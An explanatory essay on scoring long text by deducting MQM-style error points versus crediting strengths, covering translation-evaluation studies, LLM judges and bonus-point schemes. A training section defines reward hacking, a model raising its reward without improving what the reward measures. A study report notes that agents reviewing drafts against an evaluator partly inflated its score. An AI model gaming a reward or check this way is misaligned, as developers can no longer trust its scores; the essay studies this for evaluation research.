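# Scoring Long Text by Deducting Errors or by Crediting Strengths

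## How error deduction works and why a dull text can score full marks

An evaluator can score a piece of writing by rating a few broad qualities of the whole text, such as readability, or by going through it line by line and counting the errors. *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary from a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group, calls the first method holistic evaluation and the second analytic evaluation. Analytic schemes usually turn the error count into a grade by deduction scoring, in which every text starts from a fixed maximum, most often 100, and loses points for each error the evaluator marks.

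Deduction scoring matured in the translation trade, where every text can be checked against an original. Language models now write a great deal of long text that has no original, and developers use many kinds of scores, including deduction scores, to compare and train these models. A text with almost no content contains almost no errors to deduct. Translators could mostly ignore this, but it begins to matter when developers use deduction scores on text without an original.

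This section examines Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for grading translations. It consists of an error typology, which is a fixed list of error types that annotators mark in a text, and a scoring model, which is the arithmetic that turns the marks into a grade. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) traces MQM to an EU-funded project that published the first version in 2014. Translation companies use it widely, and WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has used it to judge competing translation systems since 2021.

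### From a marked span to a score

According to *Preliminary Stage*, a chapter of an online MQM tutorial, there is no universal metric, because an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. Before anyone reads the translation, the project manager picks the error types that fit the specifications the client and translator agreed on. The typology has seven top-level headings: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (such as date formats), appropriateness for the audience, and design. The full version has some 200 subcategories. The glossary defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or good translation "according to specifications".

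The annotator then reads the translation against its source, highlights each span that contains an error, and gives the span a type and a severity. Each severity carries a severity weight, the number of points the error costs. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, use the common four levels and define them plainly:

- A neutral error costs 0 points. A better wording exists, but the translation is not really wrong.
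- A minor error costs 1 point. It leaves readability and comprehension intact.
- A major error costs 5 points. It affects comprehension, readability or relevance.
- A critical error costs 25 points. It makes the content false or unusable, so that someone has to rewrite it entirely.

Adding up the points gives a penalty total, P. Dividing P by the number of words, N, makes long and short texts comparable, and subtracting the result from the maximum gives the score:

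score = 100 − 100 × P / N

A manager can also attach a weight to a whole error type. The default is 1, but a company that sells a brand image may double the penalty for style errors, and one that sells legal translation may do the same for accuracy errors. In the sample table of *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a later chapter of the same tutorial, a text loses 20 points instead of 10 for two major errors of a type with weight 2.

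Minder and colleagues used eTranslation to translate the abstract of a scientific publication into French and marked 21 errors in the result, 16 minor and 5 major. Three of the major errors concerned complex noun phrases. At 1 point per minor error and 5 per major error, the deductions total 41 points. The English source has 147 words, so this equals 27.89 points per 100 words. Subtracting that from 100 gives a score of 72.11.

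The weights are conventions chosen for practical reasons. WMT adopted the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which fixed a minor error at 1 point and tested every weight for a major error up to the 10 points that the MQM standard then recommended. The team chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They dropped the critical level as too subjective for general use, kept 25 points for a segment so garbled that nobody can identify its separate errors, and deducted 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Their version also doesn't divide by length. Each segment, typically a sentence or a short paragraph, gets a penalty between 0, labelled perfect, and 25. Researchers still use these weights, for example in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026).

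### Three texts

Now take the formula out of translation. Suppose a town council asks why fewer people ride its buses, and three invented answers come back.

Texts A and B have 500 words each. Text A says that public transport matters to many communities, that ridership depends on a range of factors, and that the council should consider all stakeholders. Every sentence is correct. Text B shows that nearly all of the loss comes from two routes, and that both lost their riders when the hospital changed its shift times but the timetable stayed the same. It also contains one major error, a figure wrong enough to mislead the reader, and three minor errors. Text C has 20 words and says that the question is complex and the answer depends on local circumstances.

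| Text | Words | Errors | Points | Points per 100 words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bland | 500 | none | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B: insightful | 500 | 1 major, 3 minor | 8 | 1.6 | 98.4 |
| C: non-answer | 20 | none | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Near the top of the scale, a gap of 1.6 can decide whether a text passes. In the running example that Lommel and colleagues use, the tolerance is 10 points per 1,000 words, which puts the pass mark at 99. Text B, at 16 points per 1,000 words, fails. Evaluators often stretch the top of the scale to make such differences visible, a step called calibration. If they place the pass mark at 90, Text B gets 84 while the other two keep their 100. Under a looser tolerance, such as the 28 points per 1,000 words that Lommel and colleagues imagine for technical help that users write for one another, Text B would pass but still come last.

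The minimum-length rule does not exclude Text C either. Lommel and colleagues hold that error counting cannot measure a sample of fewer than 250 words, because chance plays too large a part, but they exempt samples that cover the entire text, as Text C does.

This happens because P cannot fall below zero, so no score can exceed 100, and every text without a marked error scores exactly 100. This maximum is called the ceiling, and the score cannot rank the texts that reach it. A brilliant error-free essay would tie with Texts A and C.

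The formula also has no term for content. If the writer of Text B adds a paragraph with a new and correct finding, P does not change. The score still rises because N grows and the same errors are spread over more words. Another 500 correct words would bring Text B to 99.2, but so would 500 words of error-free padding. In translation, added words usually don't raise the score at all, because evaluators usually take N from the source text. Adding a sentence to a text that already scores 100 cannot raise its score, but an error in that sentence would lower it.

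Each error does lower a short text's score sharply. One minor error in Text C would take off 5 points, and one major error 25. A large buyer of translations, whom Lommel and colleagues quote, complained that the scoring was too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones. But the harshness does little to penalize Text C for being evasive, since a text of 20 words has few places for errors to occur.

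*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the 2024 WMT evaluation the best system for each language almost always got between 90 and 100 points from human annotators, and that the top systems made hardly any errors from English into Spanish. The annotators marked errors and then gave an overall rating from 0 to 100, a procedure called Error Span Annotation, so these points are not deduction scores. Deduction would crowd the top of the scale even more, because segments without errors would tie exactly.

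Some of that crowding comes from hurried reading. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had professional linguists go over part of the same English-to-Russian material. WMT's annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors on average, while the linguists spent over six minutes and marked 4.66. With MQM weights applied to both sets of marks, WMT's separated the eight competitors (seven systems and a human translator) into four groups, and the linguists' separated all eight. The linguists also used a finer protocol, but that explains only part of the difference, since a third group followed WMT's own procedure with more time and marked 3.34 errors per segment. Layout matters as well. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators who saw two translations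 side by side caught many accuracy errors that ordinary MQM marking had missed.

So whether a text has "no marked errors" depends partly on the annotator, and a better annotator will find errors in many texts that had full marks. This doesn't help Text B, because a more careful reading can only deduct more points, and a text full of specific claims gives a careful reader more to check than a text with none.

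### Blandness as an error type

The obvious fix is to count blandness as an error. MQM allows this because users can add their own error types. An annotator could then mark Text A as "bland" and Text C as "uninformative", which would lower their scores.

The existing error types closest to "bland" show what such a type would need. The 2018 draft list of issue types from W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* includes omission, for content missing from a translation, and "incomplete procedure", for a service manual that skips steps needed to finish the job. "End-user suitability" covers a text too complex for the high-school students it addresses, and "awkward" covers wordy, tangled sentences. Apart from "awkward", which concerns wording that the annotator can point to, each of these types compares the text with something outside it: the source, a procedure that has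 to work, or a known group of readers. "Bland" has no such standard for comparison, and even style in general, which has had its own heading for years, appears in a W3C working list with the note that it "requires guidance for determination of whether errors".

Without a standard for comparison, the annotator does not know where to mark an error or how many to mark. A mistranslated word can be marked where it occurs, but an insight the writer never had is not missing from any particular place. If the annotator marks Text A as a whole with one major error for blandness, it loses 5 points over 500 words and scores 99, still ahead of Text B. A single critical error would lower the score to 95, as would a minor error in each of 25 dull sentences. Text C would score 75 with one major error and −25 with one critical error. The annotator has no basis in the texts for deciding which of these markings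 is right.

The council could repair the scheme by listing ten things that a good answer should contain, such as the size of the loss, the routes affected and a comparison with a neighbouring town, and telling annotators to deduct w points for each one missing. Texts A and C would then score much lower, and two annotators would probably agree on how much lower. But the repaired scheme would in effect credit content. Leaving length aside, a text that contains k of the ten things scores 100 − w(10 − k), which equals (100 − 10w) + wk, so the scheme ranks texts exactly as giving w points for each thing present would. Whoever writes the list has to make the hard judgement about what is worth saying. Such a list is a rubric, a set of weighted criteria, often written for one prompt, that a judge marks as met or not met.

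Even then, the score can reward only what someone thought to list. If nobody on the council had thought of the hospital's shift times, Text B's best observation would earn nothing.

### Why deduction became the standard

None of this makes deduction scoring foolish. It solved a real problem, and in its home field it solved it rather well.

An MQM mark identifies a span of text, a type of error and a severity, so the translator can look at the place, agree or object, and repair it. A comment that the text "reads clumsily" gives the translator nothing to act on or contest. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), for example, experts in ancient Greek checked 60 machine translations of Galen, the physician of antiquity. At least two of them tagged every passage, and then they met and argued over types and severities until they agreed on each one, which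 would be hard to do with only an overall score such as 7 out of 10.

Evaluators can also reuse the error marks to compute new scores. Someone who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate without having anyone reread the texts. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) uses the marks from two years of WMT evaluations to compute separate scores for fluency and faithfulness to the source.

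The evidence also suggests that error marking is more reliable than plain rating. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in ten German translations of the same English news texts, three of them by humans. WMT's original ratings had ranked one of the human translations last, but under MQM it came third, behind the other two. Professional translators who only rated the translations from 0 to 6 also ranked the three human ones highest, so much of the improvement came from using professional translators. Error marking widened the gap between human and machine translations and brought better agreement between raters than plain ratings did. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the agreement figures from that work, 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, which still reflect considerable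 disagreement.

What justifies the whole approach is a premise that Freitag and colleagues state openly: any ranking of translations already rests, implicitly, on an identification of errors and other imperfections. For translation this is close to true, because the source has settled what the text must say. Hand in Text C as the translation of a 500-word article and the annotator will find one enormous omission. Text A would fare no better if the article had contained Text B's findings. The source does the work of the council's list, at no extra cost, and the same holds for a service manual or any other text with a tight specification. (Translators do complain that excellent work earns nothing extra, and the industry's answer is the bonus point, which adds to the score for an especially good passage.)

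Unlike a translation, an essay or an answer to an open question has no source text. Without one, the premise that a text with no errors is perfect fails, since a reader may rank one error-free essay above another because only one has something to say. People can easily keep equating flawless with perfect when they move from scoring translations to scoring essays. Researchers already do so in their instructions for language models. The evaluation prompt in *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), for example, uses the label "No Errors" for a translation that is "perfect".

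### From a score to a training signal

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one language model to judge text written by another. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, follow the MQM procedure closely. The judge receives the guidelines and some worked examples, then marks error spans and sorts them by severity. A fixed rule outside the model then subtracts the points. Such judges err in both directions. Zhan and colleagues found that they marked errors in translations where human annotators had marked none. In the comparison by Popov and colleagues, a judge built on GPT-4o found only 44% of the errors that the professional linguists had marked.

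Once a machine can produce the score, developers can use it for training as well as measurement, by making it the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The usual method is reinforcement learning on sampled answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, choosing its words partly at random, and each answer receives a reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with an above-average reward become more probable and those with a below-average reward less so. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. The model learns only from differences in reward among its own answers, without being shown an ideal one. If Texts A, B and C were the sample and the deduction score were the reward, training would make only Text B less probable.

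A reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model may find ways to raise it without improving, or while worsening, the thing it was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. One common restraint is the KL penalty, a training term that charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. (The letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians who devised the underlying measure.) The developer keeps a copy of the model as it was before this training and compares how probable each answer is under the new version and under the old. Training then maximises

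average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

where the averages run over the answers that the new version writes, and β is a number that the developer picks. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was costs about 2.3β. With β at zero the model goes wherever the reward leads, and with a large β it hardly moves. The charge depends only on how far the model has moved from its old habits, so a shift toward better answers costs as much as an equally large shift toward worse ones.

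## Where error scores and judged quality disagree

The three invented answers show that a deduction score can miss quality. To learn how often this happens with real texts, researchers need texts that people have judged both by marking errors and in some other way, such as giving an overall rating or choosing between two versions. Most studies of this kind concern translation. Literary translation is the main test because a translator can render every sentence of a novel correctly and still produce a flat book.

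Error scores and judged quality agree more often than critics of error counting tend to suggest. They disagree mostly when all the translations being compared are good.

### Expert error marking against quick ratings

The best evidence for error marking comes from Freitag and colleagues' study of news translations from English to German and Chinese to English. For each language pair, six professionals marked errors and six others gave plain ratings. Each segment had three judges from each group. Crowd workers also rated the translations.

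For Chinese to English, the methods produced very different rankings. One of the human translations came last of nine outputs in WMT's ratings and seventh of ten with the crowd workers. The professionals who marked errors ranked it second, at 3.62 penalty points per segment, just behind the other human translation at 3.43. The best machine system had 5.03. The professionals who only gave ratings also ranked the two human translations highest, and their ranking of the systems mostly matched the error-based ranking.

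The two groups of professionals agreed much less on single segments, with a Kendall's tau correlation of about 0.5. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.5 means they agree on three pairs in four. Averaging over more than a thousand segments cancels these disagreements if they run in both directions, but not if one method consistently overlooks something.

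Freitag and colleagues also suggest why marking errors helps. In the German translation that came last in WMT's ratings, linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Crowd workers seem to favour literal translations, which are easier to check. An annotator who has to highlight an error must first find one, and so is less free to mark a sentence down just because its wording is unfamiliar.

Error marks also agree with judged quality in fiction when the translations are weak. For *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023), Karpinska and Iyyer hired translators to compare 720 pairs of machine-translated paragraphs from novels, across 18 language pairs. The translators marked the errors in both versions, chose the better one and explained why. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, made fewer errors in all 18 language pairs when it translated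 whole paragraphs rather than single sentences, and the translators also preferred the whole-paragraph versions. Errors such as mistranslations and missing content were still common, so the translators had many to mark.

A much larger comparison gives a similar result for newer models. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model revises a literary translation. They compared 16 systems, which combined four models with four ways of working: no revision, a simple request to improve the text, a critique followed by a revision, and a longer step-by-step procedure. Professional translation vendors marked errors in more than a million translated words across seven language directions and gave each output an overall rating from 0 to 100.

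For every model, both measures ranked the simple request first, the critique second, the unrevised translation third and the step-by-step procedure last. A stricter check is to compare the published averages for all 120 pairs of the 16 systems. The error score and the overall rating gave the same order for 111 pairs and opposite orders for eight, with one tie. The same annotators produced both scores, which probably increased the agreement. Error scores ranged from about 16 to 53 on a scale that ends at 100, so no system was near the maximum.

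### Strong translations of fiction

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, tested what happens when the competing translations are better. They collected 188 paragraphs of classic and contemporary literature in four language pairs drawn from English, German and Chinese. Each paragraph had at least one published human translation, and the other translations came from nine machine systems. For each language pair, one student who was a native speaker of the target language marked errors with the usual MQM weights and also rated every translation from 0 to 6. On a sample of 15 to 23 paragraphs per pair, the same students compared four or five translations side by side, without knowing their sources, and picked the best and the worst. Professional translators rated a sample for three of the four pairs.

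Zhang and colleagues then asked how often each method put the human translation ahead. This assumes that the published human translation is better. They defend the assumption by arguing that professional translators are trained, have the whole book in front of them and can look up its cultural background.

| Judges and method | Human ahead of the strongest systems | Human ahead of the weaker systems |
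|---|---|---|
| Students, MQM errors | 42.7% | 91.0% |
| Students, 0–6 rating | 42.5% | 87.3% |
| Students, best-worst choice | 82.1% | not tested |
| Professionals, 0–6 rating | 94.4% | not tested |

The strongest systems were GPT-4o, DeepL, Google Translate and, for language pairs that include Chinese, the open model Qwen 2. The human translation came out ahead on the students' error marks less than half as often against these systems as against the weaker ones, even though the same students used the same scheme.

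The students' plain ratings, which involve no error counting, failed just as often as their error scores, so error counting alone does not explain the failures. Both methods score each translation on a scale that allows ties, and a tie counted as a failure, whereas best-worst choice forces a decision. Ties are not the whole explanation either, since the professionals reached 94.4% on the same 0–6 scale. They also marked errors, but freely and without the MQM typology, so the comparison cannot show how well expert MQM would have done. The safest reading is that inexperienced judges struggle to score good translations on an absolute scale, whether or not they count errors. Even so, the students' error scores correctly ranked the human translations above GPT-4o's on average, by 0.4 points per sentence over the whole collection.

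Later work has tested stronger models than GPT-4o on longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues had two AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, draft, review and revise English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Fifteen avid readers, each taking two books, compared these with the published human translations. For each book, they read about 8,000 words of each version straight through and said which one they would rather continue. After a day's break, they compared the same text side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and poor wording and choosing the better version of each passage.

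After reading straight through, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could be due to chance. In the passage-by-passage comparison, they preferred it in 522 of 772 judgements, which is statistically significant. Most readers had expected the machine translation to be worse or easier to spot. The readers identified it in only 17 of 30 comparisons, and in 28 of 30 they thought the version they preferred was the human one.

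Readers highlighted 100.7 words of poor wording per 1,000 in the machine translations and 42.9 in the human ones, so a score that only deducted for poor wording would have favored the human translations on average, as the readers did. But it would have left out the good wording, which readers highlighted at 107.8 words per 1,000 in the human translations and 68.5 in the machine ones. If a reader's net score is good words minus poor words, the human translations led by about 97 words per 1,000, and about 40% of that lead came from good wording.

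Excluding ties, readers chose the version with the higher net score in 691 of 755 judgements (91.5%). That is less impressive than it looks, because the same person highlighted the wording and made the choice in one sitting. The figure also combines both kinds of highlight, so it doesn't show how well the poor ones alone would have predicted the choice.

Ferstler and colleagues ran three automatic evaluators on the same passages, and all three contradicted the readers by favouring the machine translations. One was MetricX-QE, a model trained to score translations partly on MQM error marks. Another, LiTransProQA, uses a language model to answer questions about a literary translation. It gave the machine versions 0.996 on average and the human ones 0.920. The translation agents had used a modified version of LiTransProQA to review their own drafts, so revising toward the test partly explains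 the near-perfect score.

Readers also disagree with each other about quality, so an error score that conflicts with one reader's judgment may well match another's. Each book had two readers, who preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books. On single passages they agreed 63.7% of the time, and 79.5% when both thought one version was much better. The machine translation's share of passage votes ranged from 4% for one novel to 88% for another.

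### Why the two measures come apart

An error score can differ from judged quality because texts tie at the ceiling, because the severity weights are wrong, or because annotators mark bold choices as errors. Researchers can tell these causes apart. Texts at the ceiling have no marked errors, so they stay tied when the weights change. If the weights are wrong, rescoring the same marks with new weights changes the ranking. If an annotator has marked a bold choice as an error, an expert who looks at the highlighted words will reject the mark.

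The ceiling matters more when annotators find fewer errors. If errors fell at random and independently, at an average of m per segment, the chance that a segment had none would be e^(−m). At the 4.66 errors per segment that Popov and colleagues' linguists marked, fewer than 1 segment in 100 would have no error. At the 0.65 that WMT's annotators marked, about 52 in 100 would have none, and two such translations of a segment would tie at the ceiling about 27 times in 100. Real errors cluster in difficult sentences, so the exact shares will differ, but ties at the ceiling will still be more common when annotators mark fewer errors.

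Freitag and colleagues can be right about error marking while Zhang and colleagues are right about its limits, because the method works better when there are more errors to find. In the news translations of 2020, machine systems received nearly three times as many penalty points as human translators from English into German, and one and a half times as many from Chinese into English. With that many errors, careful marking separated human from machine translations better than crowd workers' impressions did. When strong systems make few errors, more comparisons end in ties or depend on a single minor error. This affects comparisons of single paragraphs first. Averages over a whole test set can still rank two systems correctly, because their totals are rarely exactly the same.

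The ceiling explains only part of the students' results, however. The students found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, although these fell short of the human versions in wording or overall style. But their error scores failed to rank the human translation first in 57.3% of cases, and those GPT-4o translations can account for at most about 17 of the 57 percentage points. Translations by the other strong systems in which the students found no errors would add some more, but in many cases the students must have marked at least as many errors in the human translation as in a machine one.

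A milder form of the problem occurs when a score is near its maximum and has little room to rise. Before any revision, translations by DeepSeek-V3, one of the models Tan and colleagues studied, scored 91.4 out of 100 for fluency, based on the professionals' error marks. The simple request to improve the text raised the score by 1.6 points. In a separate test, professional translators compared the model's original and revised German and Spanish translations side by side. Excluding ties, they found the revised passage more fluent in 78 of 80 cases. Many small, consistent improvements would produce both results, but the 1.6-point gain alone gives little sign that the preference was almost unanimous.

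The same two methods gave opposite results on accuracy. The error score fell by 0.6, but translators who compared the versions preferred the revised one in 51 of the 67 cases that were not ties. Nearly all of that preference came from Spanish, where they chose the revised version in 37 of 40 cases. For German, they were evenly split, choosing it in 14 of 27. The error score also covered five other language directions, so the difference may come from the choice of languages rather than the methods.

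**The severity weights.** Popov and colleagues argue that the usual weights have become too coarse for systems near human level, and they propose a replacement that they call RATE. It has five severity levels where WMT's version of MQM relies on two, a shorter list of error types, and separate ratings for accuracy and fluency on a scale of 1 to 100. Their 13 linguists used it on the English-to-Russian material, 497 segments of which 63 were literary. Because the linguists recorded both errors and ratings, the team could calculate several scores from the same reading. These are the results for the top three of the eight translations:

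| Translation | Accuracy rating | Fluency rating | Average rating | MQM penalty | Sum of severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 | 9.38 | 12.15 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 | 8.21 | 11.25 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 | 9.27 | 12.56 |

In the last two columns, lower is better. The human translation narrowly ranks first on average rating but third on MQM penalty. Claude 3.5 has a slightly lower penalty than the human translation, even though the linguists rated its fluency more than eight points lower.

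The weights produce much of this difference. To calculate the MQM penalty, Popov and colleagues counted severity levels 4 and 5 as major errors and levels 2 and 3 as minor ones, so a level-4 error adds five times as much to the penalty as a level-3 error. Errors of meaning had an average severity of 3.89, while errors of grammar, style and other aspects of form were about twice as common but averaged only 2.74. Grouping the levels into major and minor therefore penalizes errors of meaning much more heavily than errors of form. If we add up the severity levels instead, a level-4 error counts only a third more than a level-3 error, and the human translation moves ahead of Claude 3.5.

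The evidence is modest because the three sums of severity levels do not differ significantly. The ratings are not a neutral standard either, since averaging accuracy and fluency gives them equal weight. Equal weighting may suit a novel, but a client who orders a contract translation would probably accept stiff prose to avoid a mistranslated clause.

The weight a score gives to meaning affects many rankings. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* ranks the systems in five WMT evaluations once by errors of meaning and once by errors of fluency. The two rankings disagree on 133 of 463 pairs of systems, or 29%. The ranking by total MQM score matches the meaning ranking on 96% of pairs on average and the fluency ranking on 76%. Heavier penalties for errors of meaning are one possible reason. Another is that the systems differed more in meaning than in fluency, and the part of a sum that varies more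 dominates the total. If all the systems conveyed the meaning equally well, the ranking would shift toward fluency even with the same weights.

Literary translators deliberately omit things, add things and change the meaning when the new language calls for it. The professionals who worked with Zhang and colleagues objected to error counting for this reason. Freitag and colleagues' figures may show the same problem. In translation from English into German, humans did better than machines on nearly every type of error but received more than twice as many penalty points for additions. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the translators gave up some accuracy for fluency. An error typology labels an unsupported addition the same way whether or not it was a good choice.

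*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, comparing professional literary translators with a language model as judges of translations. The study used six texts of about 150 words each, half in English and half in Russian: two poems and extracts from two short stories and two thrillers. Each text had a human translation, a machine translation by GPT-4o, and a version of the machine translation corrected by a professional. Professionals marked errors in all three and could also award bonus points, which the industry calls kudos. GPT-5.2 then marked errors in the same translations. The results cover translation from English into Dutch and Catalan, and from Russian into Dutch.

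The professionals marked roughly 50 errors in the human translations and 155 in the machine translations. GPT-5.2 marked roughly 105 in the human translations and 110 in the machine translations, so by its count the two were almost equally good. Only 28.3% of the errors it marked overlapped with one that a professional had marked. It also tended to penalize correct cultural adaptation. For example, it marked the human translator's Dutch "first floor" as an error, although Europeans use that term for what Americans call the second floor.

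The professionals awarded kudos 38 times, and GPT-5.2 marked 15 of those passages as errors. In one English text, a character is "inwardly assenting". The human translator used a Dutch phrase that means roughly "had to tacitly agree". The professionals gave this phrase kudos, but GPT-5.2 marked it as an error.

The set of texts is small, and the translators who wrote the human versions also helped mark the errors, which may have made them lenient toward their own work. The result is also weak evidence against error marking by experts, since the professionals' marks clearly separated human from machine translation. The danger is greater when a model marks the errors, as it must if the score is to serve as a training reward. GPT-5.2 classed seven of the 15 praised passages as major errors. With the usual weights, one major error in a 150-word text takes 3.3 points off a score of 100, so the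 translator would have scored higher with a plainer phrase that the judge left unmarked.

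## Adding bonus points to an error count

The simplest way to credit good writing within deduction scoring is to add bonus points. The evaluator marks errors as before but also marks especially good passages, and each of these takes something off the penalty total. If K is the sum of the bonus points, the formula becomes

score = 100 − 100 × (P − K) / N

Text B, the insightful answer about the buses, has 8 penalty points in 500 words and scores 98.4. Suppose the evaluator gives it two bonuses of 2 points, one for tracing the loss to two routes and one for connecting it with the hospital's shift times. The penalty falls from 8 to 4 and the score rises to 99.2. Text A, which has no errors but no substance, still scores higher, at 100.

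Both texts have the same length, so Text B scores higher than Text A only if its bonuses add up to more than its 8 penalty points. With two bonuses, each has to be worth more than 4 points, which is nearly as much as the penalty for a major error.

| Points per bonus | Penalty after two bonuses | Text B, no cap | Text B, cap at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
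| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | −2 | 100.4 | 100 |

If the scale stops at 100, a bonus can only cancel an error. Text B can tie with Text A but never pass it, and a brilliant essay with no errors gains nothing from bonuses. More texts also end up tied at 100, because texts with errors can now reach it.

Removing the cap solves this but creates a problem with short texts, because the formula divides the bonuses by the number of words. A single 2-point bonus adds 0.4 to the score of a 500-word text and 10 to the score of a 20-word text. A 20-word reply with no errors and one well-chosen phrase would score 110 and beat Text B at every bonus size in the table. Dividing by length makes sense for errors, since a long text has more places for them to occur, but an insight isn't worth less because it appears in a long report. The evaluator could instead add the bonuses after the division. Text B would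 then score 98.4 + 4 = 102.4 with the original 2-point bonuses and beat Text A, but long texts could collect more bonuses just by being long.

### Bonus points in exams

Translation teachers have awarded bonus points since at least the 1990s. *Different Methods of Evaluating Student Translations* (Waddington, 2001) describes a marking scheme that the Spanish translation scholar Hurtado Albir published in 1995. The marker deducts 2 points for a serious error and 1 for a minor one, and adds 1 point for a good solution to a translation problem and 2 for an exceptionally good one. The marker then subtracts the net loss from 110 and divides by 11 to get a mark on the Spanish scale, which runs from 0 to 10 with a pass at 5. A student with a net loss of 66 points gets (110 − 66) / 11 = 4 and fails.

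An exceptional solution therefore cancels exactly one serious error. Text B would lose 5 points for its errors and gain 4 for two exceptional solutions, for a mark of 109 / 11 = 9.91 against Text A's 10. A third exceptional solution would raise Text B's mark to 10.09, if the marker allowed marks above 10.

Waddington tested the scheme on 64 second-year students who had translated a 330-word newspaper editorial from Spanish into English. Five teachers marked the translations by this scheme, by a second error count that deducted more when an error spoiled more text, and by a single overall grade. A fourth method combined the second error count and the overall grade. He compared the marks with 17 outside measures of the students, including their results in other translation exams and their teachers' opinions. All four methods correlated with the students' general translation competence, and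 none proved more valid than the others.

The bonuses did not visibly improve the marks, but the comparison did not isolate their effect, because the two error counts also differed in other ways. The exam was also poorly suited to showing a benefit, since bonuses matter most among texts that are nearly free of errors. This scheme allows for many errors, as a student could lose 55 points on those 330 words and still pass, and one exceptional solution adds only 0.18 to the mark.

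In the certification exam of the American Translators Association (ATA), graders add up error points, and a candidate fails at 18. Graders can also award quality points for exceptional passages, which they subtract from the error total, but only up to a fixed number. With a cap of three points, for example, a candidate with 20 error points could still pass, while one with 25 would fail however good the best sentences were. The cap does little harm here because the exam only has to establish whether a candidate is competent. It doesn't need to distinguish a brilliant translation from a flat one if both pass.

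Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015), in *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, rebuilt the exam's error marking within MQM. They found equivalents for 22 of its 24 error categories, and the failing total of 18 points became a score of 82. Their formula has no term for quality points, but it gives an unusual credit by subtracting the language errors in the source text from those in the translation. If a translator corrected all three minor grammar errors in a 100-word source and made no new ones, the translation would score 103.

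### Kudos in translation software

Some translation tools let reviewers record kudos but don't count them in the score. Smartling, which sells translation management software, uses the common severity weights for errors. According to Smartling's *What is MQM*, reviewers record kudos under the "Neutral" severity, which has a default weight of 0. Customers can change the weights, but reviewers also use "Neutral" for suggestions that are a matter of taste. If a customer could give "Neutral" a negative weight, those suggestions would raise the translator's score along with the kudos.

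Some customers want praise to affect the score. *Add Kudos to LQA* (linguistic quality assurance) is a user's request to Phrase, another software company. The user complained that reviewers had no way to give kudos, and asked for a kudos level that each client could set to −2 or −3 points, so that good work would offset some of the mistakes. The stated purpose was to motivate translators.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the weight at 0. A client who orders a translation often uses the score to decide whether it can be released as it is. A text with ten errors needs ten corrections, however good the rest of it is, and adding credit for strengths would hide how much work is left. The case is much weaker if the client uses the same score to choose between translators.

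### Creative shifts

A reviewer who awards kudos has to notice the good passages unprompted. For *Creativity in translation*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022) instead had the places where a translator could show creativity marked before anyone reviewed the translations. Two experienced translators went through the 2,548 English words of Kurt Vonnegut's story "2BR02B" and marked 185 "units of creative potential". These are places where a translator will probably have to solve a problem instead of working by routine, such as metaphors, puns, idioms, invented words and cultural references.

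The reviewers then classified what each translation did with each unit. A creative shift is an acceptable solution that departs from the source. The translator may choose something more general, something more specific, or something different, such as another metaphor. A solution that keeps the same idea or image is a reproduction, which earns nothing even if it reads well. Omissions and unacceptable solutions earn nothing either. The reviewers also marked errors at 0, 1, 5 or 15 points and gave kudos for exceptionally good solutions. The formula combines all of this:

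creativity score = 100 × (creative shifts / units of creative potential − (error points − kudos) / words in the source)

A correct, entirely literal translation scores 100 under deduction scoring but 0 under this formula if it receives no kudos. Only creative shifts can raise its score much higher.

Four professional translators produced the human versions, two in Catalan and two in Dutch. Each translated half of the story from scratch and post-edited (corrected) a machine translation of the other half. The machine systems had been trained on novels. Five other literary translators reviewed the results without knowing how each one was produced. The table gives the reviewers' averages, with the ordinary deduction score for the same error points in the last column.

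| Language | Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Kudos | Creativity score | Deduction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | Human | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 | 98.8 |
| Catalan | Post-edited | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 | 97.4 |
| Catalan | Machine | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 | 83.7 |
| Dutch | Human | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 | 97.1 |
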